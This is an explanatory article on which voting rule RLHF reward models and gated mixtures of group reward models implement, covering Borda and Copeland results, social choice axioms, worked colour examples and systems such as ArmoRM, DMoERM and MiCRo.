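# Which voting rule a gated mixture of reward models applies

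## Reward models, gates and voting rules

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to reflect how much people prefer that answer. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers fit a reward model to their choices, then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Annotators often disagree, sometimes along recognisable lines, so some developers fit one reward model to each group of annotators and combine the results with weights. A learned function called the gate sets the weights, which can vary from prompt to prompt.

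Any such combination settles disagreements. If one group prefers a blunt answer and another a gentle one, the weights and the sizes of the two groups determine which answer scores higher. Social choice theory studies procedures that turn many people's preferences into one decision. It treats these procedures as voting rules and compares them by the axioms they meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the field from Condorcet and Borda in the 18th century to Kenneth Arrow, Amartya Sen and Duncan Black in the 20th. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys what the theory has established about reward learning, including the result that one reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by Borda score, the average probability that an answer beats another drawn from the candidates. There appears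 to be no published theorem of this kind for gated mixtures, so the rule a gate applies has to be derived from the formulas, starting with the one for a single comparison.

### From comparisons to a reward

An annotator sees a prompt x and two answers, a and b, and picks one. The usual statistical account of that pick is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance of preferring a depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

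P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The function σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73, a gap of 2 gives 0.88 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding the same constant to every answer's reward does not affect it. Doubling every reward doubles the gaps, which makes the choices more predictable.

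*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) gives the standard explanation for this curve. Each annotator has a fixed utility u for each answer. At the moment of choice, a random disturbance drawn from a Gumbel distribution with scale τ shifts each utility, and the annotator picks the answer with the larger total. The difference between two such disturbances follows a logistic distribution, so the chance of picking a is σ((u(a) − u(b))/τ). The choices therefore reveal only utility divided by noise, and a large reward gap may reflect a strong preference or just consistent choosing. For example, an annotator with a utility gap of 1 and noise of 0.5 chooses with the same probabilities as one with a gap of 4 and noise of 2, because both have a reward gap of 2.

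Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely. This is equivalent to minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻)))), where y⁺ is the answer the annotator chose and y⁻ the one passed over. For a single pair considered alone, if a share p of the choices favour a and the reward gap is d, the average loss is −p log σ(d) − (1 − p) log σ(−d). Its derivative is σ(d) − p, which is zero when σ(d) = p, that is, when d = ln(p/(1 − p)). If nine choices in ten favour a, the fitted gap is ln 9, about 2.2, whether every annotator picks a nine times in ten or nine annotators always pick a and the tenth always picks b. The fitted gap therefore doesn't show whether individual annotators are inconsistent or disagree with each other. *Differential Voting* (2026) constructs other losses whose optima correspond to other classical voting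 rules.

The reward model then steers the language model. Write π for the distribution over answers that the model produces, and π_base for the distribution it started from. Training looks for the π that maximises

average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one, and β sets how much movement a given gain in reward can buy. If training reaches the exact optimum, the result has a closed form: π(y | x) is proportional to π_base(y | x) · exp(β r(x,y)). Suppose the starting model gives one answer a probability of 0.9 and a second answer 0.1, and the second has a reward higher by 1. With β = 1 the second answer rises to 0.23. With β = 5 it rises to 0.94. As Halpern and colleagues point out, strong optimisation can turn a small gap in reward into a large shift in behaviour, so a slight error in how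 the reward settles a disagreement need not stay slight.

### Group rewards and gates

A group reward, r_k(x,y), is a reward model fitted only to group k's comparisons. Developers may know the groups in advance, for instance from demographic records, or infer them. In *MiCRo*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025) infer them by treating group membership as a hidden variable and learning a preset number of groups from comparisons without group labels.

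A gate gives each group a weight g_k(x) that is never negative, with the weights summing to one. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, obtain such weights from a small neural network that reads the prompt and ends in a softmax, a function that converts any list of numbers into positive shares of one. Two ways of using the weights are in circulation. One adds up the rewards:

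R(x,y) = Σ g_k(x) r_k(x,y)

This is the gated reward, the form that Wang and colleagues use. The other leaves the rewards apart and averages the groups' probabilities of choosing a over b:

P(a preferred to b) = Σ g_k(x) σ(r_k(x,a) − r_k(x,b))

This is the gated choice probability, which Shen and colleagues fit to data. Both sums run over the groups k.

Adding rewards and averaging probabilities can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose one group has weight 0.3 and prefers a by a reward gap of 4, while the other has weight 0.7 and prefers b by a gap of 1. Adding rewards puts a ahead by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5. Averaging the probabilities of preferring a gives 0.3 × 0.982 + 0.7 × 0.269 = 0.483, just under a half, so b is ahead. The results differ because adding rewards counts the smaller group's large gap in full, while averaging counts it for little more than a gap of 3, since no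 probability can exceed one.

### Three colours and five annotators

A small example shows most of what different gates do. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) describes five people naming their favourite colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green.

Rankings alone do not feed a gate, which needs numbers. The simplest choice spaces each group's rewards evenly around zero:

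| Answer | Group 1 (two annotators) | Group 2 (three annotators) |
|---|---|---|
| Red | s1 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | −s2 |
| Blue | −s1 | s2 |

The positive numbers s1 and s2 are the groups' reward scales, which set how far apart each group's rewards lie. Under Bradley-Terry, a larger scale means members follow their group's ranking more consistently. If s1 = 1, members of group 1 choose red over green with probability σ(1) = 0.73 and red over blue with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If s1 = 3, these probabilities are 0.95 and 0.998. If members always followed their ranking, the fitted scale would grow without limit, so a finite scale implies that some recorded choices went against the ranking. Even spacing is a simplification, since a real group might be nearly indifferent between its top two colours and firmly against the third.

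### Voters, ballots and outcomes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* defines a profile as the full set of voters' ballots, and a voting method as a rule that assigns a group decision to every possible profile. Applying these terms to reward models takes some idealising, because the two settings differ in ways that Dai and Fleisig (2024) list in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, and theorists commonly assume that every voter ranks them all. An annotator compares only a few pairs of the unlimited possible answers, and the reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared. To isolate the voting rule, one fixes a single prompt and a short list of answers, and assumes that each group's reward reproduces its choice probabilities. This sets aside errors from sparse data, which add to the effects of the rule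 itself.

The voters in a gated mixture can be defined in more than one way. In the colour example, they could be the five annotators or the two groups. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the components score qualities such as honesty and verbosity, so the voters are criteria rather than people. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) allows for this case, since social choice theory does not require voters to be human. The paper also distinguishes the people who give feedback from the stakeholders, meaning everyone the system will affect, whom the feedback-givers may represent well or badly.

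The choice of voting rule depends partly on why developers consult annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for annotators, who may extend the developers' own judgement, supply evidence, or hold some authority over the outcome. In one of the cases it considers, the first role gives little reason to add a step to the aggregation, while the other two may support weighting by group membership. A gate's weights therefore need their own justification, because a weight that is reasonable as a measure of a group's expertise may be indefensible as a measure of its right to a say.

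The ballots can be rankings or numbers. A ranking records only order, but other ballots can also record the intensity of a preference, according to the encyclopedia. Group rewards are numerical ballots, and sorting them gives each group's ranking. Some rules use only this order, while the gated reward also uses the sizes of the rewards. Those sizes mix intensity with consistency, as seen with the noise model. When the voters are groups, each ballot is already the result of a count among the group's members.

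Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* separates social welfare functions, which return a ranking of all the alternatives, from social choice functions, which return one winner. A gated reward scores every answer and so yields a ranking, from which one can take the top answer. A trained language model produces a distribution over answers, so Maura-Rivero and colleagues describe it as a probabilistic social choice function. Among such functions, they prefer the maximal lottery, a distribution that no other distribution beats on expected majority margin (the share preferring one answer to another, minus the share preferring the reverse). Gated choice probabilities give a number for each pair of answers, so a further step is needed to turn them into a ranking, a winner or a distribution over answers.

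### The axioms

Unanimity, which economists call the Pareto condition, requires a voting rule to rank one answer above another whenever every voter prefers it. All five annotators put red above green, so a rule that satisfies unanimity must do the same. The condition can apply when the voters are groups even if it doesn't apply when they are individual annotators, because two groups can each lean towards an answer that some members of both dislike.

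Anonymity requires that the result stay the same if two voters swap ballots. It excludes dictators and, as Conitzer and colleagues observe, every form of weighted voting, although they leave open whether more experienced evaluators should count for more. When the groups behind a gate differ in size, treating the groups equally requires different weights from treating the annotators equally. If each colour group has a weight of one half, each member of group 1 carries a quarter of the total weight and each member of group 2 a sixth. Weights of 2/5 and 3/5 give every annotator a fifth but make the groups unequal. Even equal shares do not guarantee anonymity among annotators, because a swap across groups changes which ballots are grouped together, and therefore changes both group rewards.

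Neutrality requires the same equal treatment of the answers. If they are relabelled on every ballot, the result should change only by the same relabelling. *A voting theory primer for rationalists* counts neutrality, with anonymity and unanimity, among the minimum requirements for a democratic method. A committee that resolves ties in favour of the status quo breaks neutrality. The trained language model also breaks it, in a sense, because when two answers have equal reward, the one that π_base favoured remains more likely, so neutrality is better tested on the reward than on the finished model.

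Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires the ranking of two answers to depend only on how voters compare those two. If group 1 moved green to the bottom of its list, nobody's view of red against blue would change, so the collective order of red and blue should not change either. If the ballots are numbers, the axiom has a weaker form, in which the ranking of two answers may also depend on the sizes of the numbers that voters give them. The same name also refers to a different property, due to the psychologist Duncan Luce, in which the ratio between the chances of choosing two answers stays fixed when other answers are added. Maura-Rivero and colleagues blame this double usage for conflicting claims that RLHF satisfies independence and that it violates it. Arrow's version, which is about rankings, is the one that matters for comparing voting rules.

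A Condorcet winner is an answer that a majority prefers to each other answer in head-to-head comparisons. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it picks such an answer whenever one exists. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 21 voters rank four candidates. Candidate C is the Condorcet winner because it beats A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7, even though A and B each have more first-place votes. Dai and Fleisig restate Condorcet consistency for reward models, using the population's average reward gap between answers instead of the number of voters who prefer each one. A rule that averages everyone's rewards always passes that version, whatever majorities prefer, so the version that counts voters is a more informative test for a gate.

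Reinforcement requires that if a voting rule puts the same answer first for two separate electorates, such as annotators hired in spring and those hired in autumn, it also puts that answer first for the two groups combined. Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, state the condition for rules that may return several tied outcomes. In the weaker form, which they call population-consistency, any outcome chosen by both electorates must be among the choices of the combined electorate. Full reinforcement adds that, if the two electorates have any choices in common, the combined electorate chooses only those.

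Independence of clones protects a result against near-copies. Two answers are clones if no voter ranks a third answer between them. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate the danger with a dinner vote in which 52% prefer a Chinese restaurant to an Indian one. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate options and its supporters split evenly, each floor gets 26%, and the Indian restaurant wins with 48% under plurality rule, where the option with the most first places wins. A chatbot that samples many answers to one prompt will often produce paraphrases, which can split the vote in the same way. In the colour example, red and green are neighbours in both groups' rankings, so they are clones by this definition, however different they look, and a clone-independent rule must treat blue the same way whether or not green is on the list.

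No rule satisfies all of these axioms. Arrow proved that, with three or more alternatives, any rule that turns every profile of rankings into a collective ranking must be a dictatorship if it satisfies unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. No rule that returns a set of winners can satisfy both Condorcet consistency and population-consistency, a result that Brandl and Brandt credit to Young and Levenglick (1978). With three alternatives, nine voters are enough to produce the conflict. Maximal lotteries satisfy both axioms by randomising.

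## One reward model fitted to everyone's votes

Most reward models have no gate. Developers pool all annotators' comparisons, ignore who made them, and fit a single Bradley-Terry model. This is the natural baseline for a gated mixture because the voting rule it applies is known exactly in the idealised case.

### Why the fit ranks by Borda score

Fix a prompt and write p(y,z) for the share of comparisons between answers y and z that favour y. Suppose that both answers in a comparison come independently from one distribution D over the candidates, and count an answer drawn against itself as a tie. The Borda score is then an answer's average share of wins:

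Borda(y) = E[p(y,z)], with z drawn from D

Suppose also that the data are unlimited and that every answer has its own reward, free to take any value. Pooled fitting then minimises

L(r) = −E[p(y,z) log σ(r(y) − r(z))], with y and z drawn from D

The proof that Halpern and colleagues give starts by differentiating this loss with respect to the reward of one answer, y. Against an opponent z, the comparisons that y wins contribute −p(y,z)(1 − σ(r(y) − r(z))), and those it loses contribute (1 − p(y,z)) σ(r(y) − r(z)). The sum of the two is σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y,z). Averaging over opponents gives

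∂L/∂r(y) = D(y) · E[σ(r(y) − r(z)) − p(y,z)]

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer, so

Borda(y) = E[σ(r(y) − r(z))]

The right-hand side is the function f(t) = E[σ(t − r(z))] evaluated at t = r(y). This function is the same for every answer, and it increases with t because each term inside the average does. One answer therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. The equation means that the fitted model predicts the correct average number of wins for each answer. With only two answers, it also predicts the correct vote share for the pair, but with three or more, it may get the shares for individual pairs wrong.

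Halpern and colleagues trace the identity to Ernst Zermelo's work of 1929. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and several later authors restated it, all assuming that a Bradley-Terry model had produced the votes. Anderson and colleagues stated it in nearly its present form in 2009. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell applied it to RLHF as a result about "hidden context", their term for anything, such as the annotator's identity, that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model.

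The proof assumes that the loss has a finite minimum, but one may not exist. If the answers split into two sets and every vote between the sets goes the same way, moving their rewards further apart always lowers the loss. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a penalty, (λ/2) Σ r(y)². When all answers are equally likely to appear, the penalty adds a multiple of r(y) to the right-hand side of the identity. That side still rises with r(y), so the reward model still ranks answers by Borda score. The proof also depends on how often each pair appears. If developers collect many comparisons for some pairs and few for others, in a pattern that no single D produces, then f differs from answer to answer and the last step of the proof fails.

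### Red, blue and a losing third colour

In the colour example, two annotators rank red over green over blue, and three rank blue over red over green. If all five vote on every pair without error, the wins are as follows.

| Answer | Against red | Against green | Against blue | Total wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red gets the highest reward when one model is fitted to everyone's votes, although three of the five annotators rank blue first. Blue is the Condorcet winner because it beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Pooled fitting is therefore not Condorcet consistent.

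Solving the identity numerically, with green's reward set to 0, gives rewards of 1.24 for blue and 1.55 for red. The rewards stay finite despite the error-free votes because the two groups disagree. The fitted model predicts that red beats blue in 58% of comparisons and green in 82%, but the true shares are 40% and 100%. The two errors cancel in red's total wins. If the starting model is equally likely to say red or blue, training with β = 10 makes red about 21 times as likely as blue.

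With green off the list, blue beats red by three votes to two, and blue's fitted reward is higher by ln(3/2), about 0.41. The order of red and blue has reversed even though no annotator changed their mind about the two, so pooled fitting violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The winner can change even if green stays on the list, because it depends on green's share of the sampled answers, g. Against green, red's share of wins is 0.4 higher than blue's (1 against 0.6). Against either of the other colours, it is 0.1 lower, counting a colour drawn against itself as half a win. Red's Borda score therefore exceeds blue's by 0.4g − 0.1(1 − g) = 0.5g − 0.1, and red wins only if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample. The candidates usually come from a language model, so how often that model produces each answer helps determine which one wins.

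The mix of annotators matters in the same way. The shares p(y,z) are calculated over comparisons rather than people, so a group's influence depends on its label share, the fraction of the comparisons on a prompt that it labels. If group 1 has label share s, red's average wins over the other two colours add up to 1 + s and blue's to 2(1 − s), so red wins if s is above one third. If everyone labels the same number of comparisons, the two red supporters have a share of 0.4 and red wins, but red would lose if the blue supporters labelled enough extra comparisons.

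Annotators can also gain by misreporting their preferences. This is a known weakness of Borda, and Siththaranjan and colleagues apply the result to reward models. If two of the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, red's total falls from 7 to 5 and green's rises from 2 to 4, so blue wins with 6.

### Why strong preferences count for little

Siththaranjan and colleagues also express the Borda score in terms of utilities. Suppose voter v has utility u_v(y) for each answer and always picks the answer with more. Let F_v(t) be the fraction of candidate answers to which v gives utility below t, counting ties as a half. Then

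Borda(y) = average over voters of F_v(u_v(y))

For a single voter v, the chance that y beats a randomly drawn answer is the fraction of answers with lower utility. This is F_v(u_v(y)), where F_v is the cumulative distribution of that voter's utilities. Averaging over voters gives the Borda score, which therefore uses each voter's utility after F_v has mapped it to between 0 and 1, rather than u_v(y) itself. If the voter's utilities have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, F_v is an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, where very strong likes and dislikes lie.

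In the colour example, a red supporter contributes 5/6 to red's score, 1/2 to green's and 1/6 to blue's, whether their reward scale s1 is 1 or 100. Red's score is (2 × 5/6 + 3 × 1/2)/5 = 0.63, and blue's is 0.57. Scale matters a little for annotators who make mistakes, since a larger scale makes their choices more consistent, but each comparison still counts as at most one win, however strongly the annotator feels.

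Their main illustration is a hypothetical chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. The company asks its customers which answers they prefer. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The majority gains slightly, and the students who depend on the grant lose a great deal. Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 unit of utility when an answer mentions the grant and 20% gain 10. Mentioning the grant then raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but the answer that mentions it wins only 20% of comparisons.

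Majority rule is the cause when there are two answers, but with three, pooled fitting can depart from average utility even when the majority prefers the answer with the higher average in every pair. In a construction by the same authors, 60% of voters value answer a at 10 and the rest value it at 0, 90% value b at 3 and the rest value it at 1, and everyone values c at 2. The 10% who value b at 1 are among those who value a at 0. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities prefer a to b, a to c and b to c. Yet pooled fitting ranks b first, because 90% of voters prefer b to c, which brings b's win rate against the other two answers to 65%, compared with 60% for a.

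Muting strong preferences can also protect people. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the minority with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, and a sum of utilities would cater to them.

### Two tests from 2023

The same paper checks the theorem on synthetic data. Each answer is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, every voter has utility a. From 0.8 upwards, half the voters have utility 2a and half have 0, so average utility is a throughout. The Borda score rises to 0.9 just below the threshold and then drops to 0.45, because the divisive answers lose half their comparisons with answers below the threshold. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda score rather than average utility.

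The second test used a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators had compared chatbot answers, half the time for helpfulness and honesty and half for harmlessness. The criterion could be guessed from the prompt, because most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data by the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the annotators, its labels matched theirs only 63% of the time.

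The team then fine-tuned Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters, into one reward model for each kind of label and another for the pooled labels. It tested them on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer, and recorded how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

| Training labels | Harmful answer scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
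|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Pooling kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but lost much of the resistance to jailbreaks. The results fit the Borda explanation but don't rule out others, because almost any compromise between the two criteria would produce a figure between 3.7% and 52.4%. The synthetic test is better evidence for the theorem.

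The researchers also trained models that give each answer a distribution of scores rather than a single score, so that disagreement shows up as spread. One version assigned probabilities to ten fixed score levels. When answers were compared by average score, the harmful answer scored higher 32.1% of the time. Comparing them by the bottom 1% of each distribution reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The pooled votes therefore held usable information about disagreement that a single score discards.

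### Majority-voted labels give a different rule

Many developers collect several votes on each pair and keep only the majority's choice. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this changes the voting rule. The derivation is the same as above, but with every share p(y,z) replaced by 1 or 0. Borda(y) becomes the fraction of opponents that y beats by a majority, so the fit ranks answers by their number of majority wins, which is the Copeland rule.

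Blue now has two wins, red one and green none, so blue comes first. The Copeland rule is Condorcet consistent, because a Condorcet winner beats every opponent and no other answer can. It satisfies unanimity, because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every answer that b beats. It must violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, by Arrow's theorem. It also ignores the size of a majority, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. The fit needs the penalty on large rewards, because a Condorcet winner never loses a majority label, so its reward would otherwise grow without limit.

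Xiao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to datasets in which each pair has one label from one annotator. Those labels are also all 1 or 0, so the fitted model ranks first any answer that wins all its recorded comparisons. They offer this as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice despite Borda's failings. But one annotator's label may not match the population's majority preference, which weakens the explanation. If a separate randomly drawn annotator labels each pair of colours, red beats both others with probability 0.4, and blue does so with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. In the remaining 24% of cases the labels form a cycle and all three colours tie, so red is still the most likely winner. A reward model that learns from many similar prompts also averages over such draws, so it again fits the vote shares and ranks answers by Borda count.

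### Paraphrases shift the result

Pooled fitting is sensitive to how many paraphrases of an answer are on the list. Suppose the candidates are red, green and four wordings of blue, and annotators are indifferent between the blue wordings. Green is now one answer in six, below the threshold of a fifth, so blue overtakes red even though nobody's preferences have changed. Red's shares of wins over the other five answers add up to 1 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.6, and those of each blue wording add up to 0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.7.

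Procaccia and colleagues, whose work Halpern and colleagues survey, fix this by reweighting the loss. They place the answers in a space where distance measures similarity, and give each answer a weight equal to the fraction of the space that is closest to it. They weight each comparison in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights. If the three colours each cover a third of the space, the four wordings of blue share one third, and the Borda scores return to 0.63 for red and 0.57 for blue, which puts red back ahead.

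Halpern and colleagues prove that, with a penalty on large rewards, adding a near-copy barely changes any reward, provided that annotators' choices change only gradually with distance. Red and green are clones in the formal sense used in voting theory, but this guarantee does not cover them, because all five annotators tell them apart. The designer also has to choose the measure of distance. As Halpern and colleagues observe, the designer no longer has to find duplicates but must decide when two answers count as close.

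### Rewards that share parameters can override everyone

If each answer's reward can be set independently, pooled fitting satisfies unanimity. When all annotators prefer a to b, anyone who prefers b to some third answer also prefers a to it, so a has the higher Borda score. But real reward models compute rewards from features of the text using a fixed number of shared parameters, so changing one answer's reward changes others too.

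*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, a linear reward that multiplies each feature by a learned weight and adds up the results. Its example has six answers in three pairs of near-copies, and two blocs of voters. The blocs disagree about almost everything, but every voter prefers one answer, c′, to its near-copy c. The fitted reward still ranks c above c′. Because the two answers are so similar, their comparison hardly affects the loss, so the disputed comparisons determine the weights, which happen to favour c. The result holds for Bradley-Terry and a wide class of other convex losses, even with complete rankings from every voter. Switching to majority labels does not help, since any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority can violate unanimity.

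Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a simpler example with a single voter, whose utility is the second feature plus half the first. Three answers with features (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1) have utilities 0.5, 0 and 0.05, so the third is slightly better than the second. A linear reward is then fitted with a weight vector of length one. Comparisons with the first answer involve much larger feature differences, so they dominate the fit, and the best weights are about (1.00, 0.06). These give the third answer a reward of −0.09, below the second answer's 0. Because the weights' length is limited, the fit favors the comparisons that reduce the loss most. With several voters, disagreement creates such a limit by itself, because large reward gaps produce a high loss on the votes of whichever side loses.

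Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail even with richer reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They conjecture the same for deeper networks and transformers of fixed size. Changing the data does restore unanimity when the reward and the voters' own utilities are linear. If comparisons cover every direction in feature space evenly and all have the same length, and at least two voters differ, the fitted reward respects every unanimous preference, including those on pairs that nobody compared. No developer has such a dataset. Rescaling can equalise the lengths, but covering every direction evenly may require reweighting or new comparisons. Even with such data, the fitted reward can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy question whether this is a fault, since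 a reward that strictly followed the majority would jump from one bloc's view to the other's as the vote passed 50%.

Ge and colleagues instead proposed a rule that does not minimise a loss. It fills a ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the answers that a linear reward can place there without overriding a unanimous preference, and chooses the one with the most majority wins. The rule satisfies unanimity and follows majority preferences whenever a linear reward can reproduce them all, but it assumes that every voter's ranking comes from a linear reward.

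Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption. They add a separate correction to each answer's reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies unanimity and Condorcet consistency. Where majority preferences form a cycle, they set some of them aside. If the method must separate m answers by a margin of η, the smallest total is at most about ηm²/4, the amount needed to ignore the features and space the answers η apart.

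Corrections exist only for answers in the training data, so a new answer is scored by the linear part alone, which can still break the axioms. A second version of the method therefore also penalises the linear part for each pair it fails to order by the required margin. The team tested this version on rankings from a study of group deliberation, in which sets of five people ranked four statements written by a language model. On samples of 500 such votes, the linear part reversed 1.39% of the unanimous and majority preferences, compared with 17.51% for a linear Bradley-Terry fit. The method was fitted to these same preferences, so the figures are weak evidence of how it handles new answers. The comparison also favours the new method because it aims to match majorities and Bradley-Terry does not.

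### The case for Borda

Borda has strengths as a rule for pooled votes. It satisfies reinforcement, meaning that if two batches of annotators judge the same candidates and the same answer comes first in both, it also comes first overall. This holds because the combined score is a weighted average of the two batches' scores. Halpern and colleagues add that Borda rewards breadth of support. An answer scores well by being acceptable against many alternatives, so the rule tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to over a divisive answer that a narrow majority prefers. Red fits this description, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank blue last. Favoring compromise is a considerable advantage for a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer.

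The classic objection, which they also report, is that such a rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. The colour example suggests a more basic problem, which is that the quality of Borda's compromise depends on the list of candidates. Red's broad support comes largely from its five wins over green, a colour that nobody ranks first. Against blue alone, only a minority prefers red. In RLHF, the list of candidates is usually whatever a language model happened to produce.

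## How gates are built and what their weights come to mean

Pooled fitting settles disagreements by Borda score. A gate can settle them differently, but the result is only as defensible as the gate's weights. Designers usually choose the components and the training data, which determine the weights, rather than setting the weights directly. In most systems built so far, the components are criteria or tasks rather than groups of people.

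### ArmoRM weighs criteria

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM in two stages in 2024. In the first stage, they produced the components by training a linear layer to predict absolute ratings of answers on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The ratings came from eight datasets. The layer sat on top of a frozen Llama-3 8B language model that others had already trained as a Bradley-Terry reward model. Ratings keep information that votes discard, since a pair of answers rated 1 and 5 produces the same vote as a pair rated 2 and 3.

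The second stage trains the gate, which takes the frozen model's representation of the prompt alone and outputs 19 weights. The gated reward R then enters the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of comparisons:

−log σ(β(R(x,y⁺) − R(x,y⁻)))

This stage changes only the gate and β, a single number that scales all the rewards. The team wanted safety to have a large weight on prompts that invite harmful answers and a small one on maths problems.

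Most of the objectives correlated strongly with verbosity, so the team subtracted λ_k times the verbosity rating from each one, with λ_k chosen to remove the correlation. The verbosity rating therefore enters the gated reward with a coefficient of −Σ g_k λ_k, summed over the other objectives. When the λs are positive, a longer answer loses reward unless its other ratings rise enough to compensate. This correction is reasonable when the components are criteria, but if they were groups of people, one group's approval would count against an answer.

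### DMoERM sends each prompt to one task

In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) uses a frozen classifier to assign each prompt to one of five categories, such as roleplay or text creation, and only that category's reward model scores the answers. Quan separated the tasks to avoid interference between them. A small model trained only on roleplay comparisons correctly predicted 56.7% of held-out roleplay preferences, compared with 52.0% for one trained on roleplay, chitchat and text creation together.

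Within each category, a separate expert judges each capability. Roleplay has six capabilities, including empathy and conversational sense. Ernie Bot, a commercial language model, supplied the preference labels for each one. A small neural network combines the experts' internal representations into one score. Because this step is not a weighted sum, it has no weights that can be read as votes. On roleplay, accuracy rose from 56% for the task's base model to 68% for the combined model.

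Annotators disagreed in this dataset too, but their disagreement does not reach the model. Two annotators judged each item, agreed 74% of the time on average, and discussed the remaining cases until they reached a consensus. Whatever rule they used to settle those cases was therefore applied before training began.

### MiCRo looks for groups in unlabelled votes

Shen and colleagues came closer to a gate over groups of people. MiCRo fits one reward model, called a head, to each of K hidden groups, together with a gate that takes the prompt as input. Training minimises

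−log Σ g_k(x) σ(r_k(x,y⁺) − r_k(x,y⁻)) + α Σ g_k(x) log g_k(x)

averaged over the comparisons, with α = 0.5. The first term is the mixture likelihood. The second is smallest when all the weights are equal, and the team added it to prevent any one head from dominating. A second stage freezes the heads and retrains the gate on a small number of comparisons that come with context, such as an instruction describing what the user wants.

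Shen and colleagues motivate the mixture with a lower bound on the loss of any single Bradley-Terry model. The bound is 2ρK times a variance, plus an entropy term, where ρ is the smallest share any group has on any prompt. The variance measures how much the groups differ in their average probability of preferring the first answer of a pair. The entropy term is the loss that would remain if the model knew each annotator's group and that group's true rewards.

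The bound applies to gated mixtures as well as single models. Its proof requires only that the model predict one probability for each pair, regardless of the annotator's group, which a gated mixture also does. The variance term is zero in the paper's own setting, where both answers are independent samples from one language model. The two answers then have the same distribution, so every group prefers the first answer half the time on average.

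A mixture's actual advantage is that it can fit the vote shares for individual pairs more accurately than a pooled model. In the colour example, the pooled model gets these shares wrong, while two heads with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 can match all three as closely as one likes if their reward scales are large enough.

### One gate for rewards and policies

In direct preference optimisation (DPO), developers train the language model on comparisons without first fitting a separate reward model. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) extends DPO to several expert language models. The same weights w_k mix the experts' distributions over answers, π = Σ w_k π_k, and combine their rewards. In Mix-DPO the weights are the same for every prompt, while in MoE-DPO a gate sets them from the prompt or from information about the user.

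The combined reward is log Σ w_k exp(r_k), a smoothed maximum that gives high expert rewards more influence than a weighted sum would. In the colour example, with both reward scales at 1 and weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the weighted sum gives red 0.4 and blue 0.2. The smoothed maximum gives red log(0.4e + 0.6) = 0.52 and blue log(0.4/e + 0.6e) = 0.58, so blue scores higher than red.

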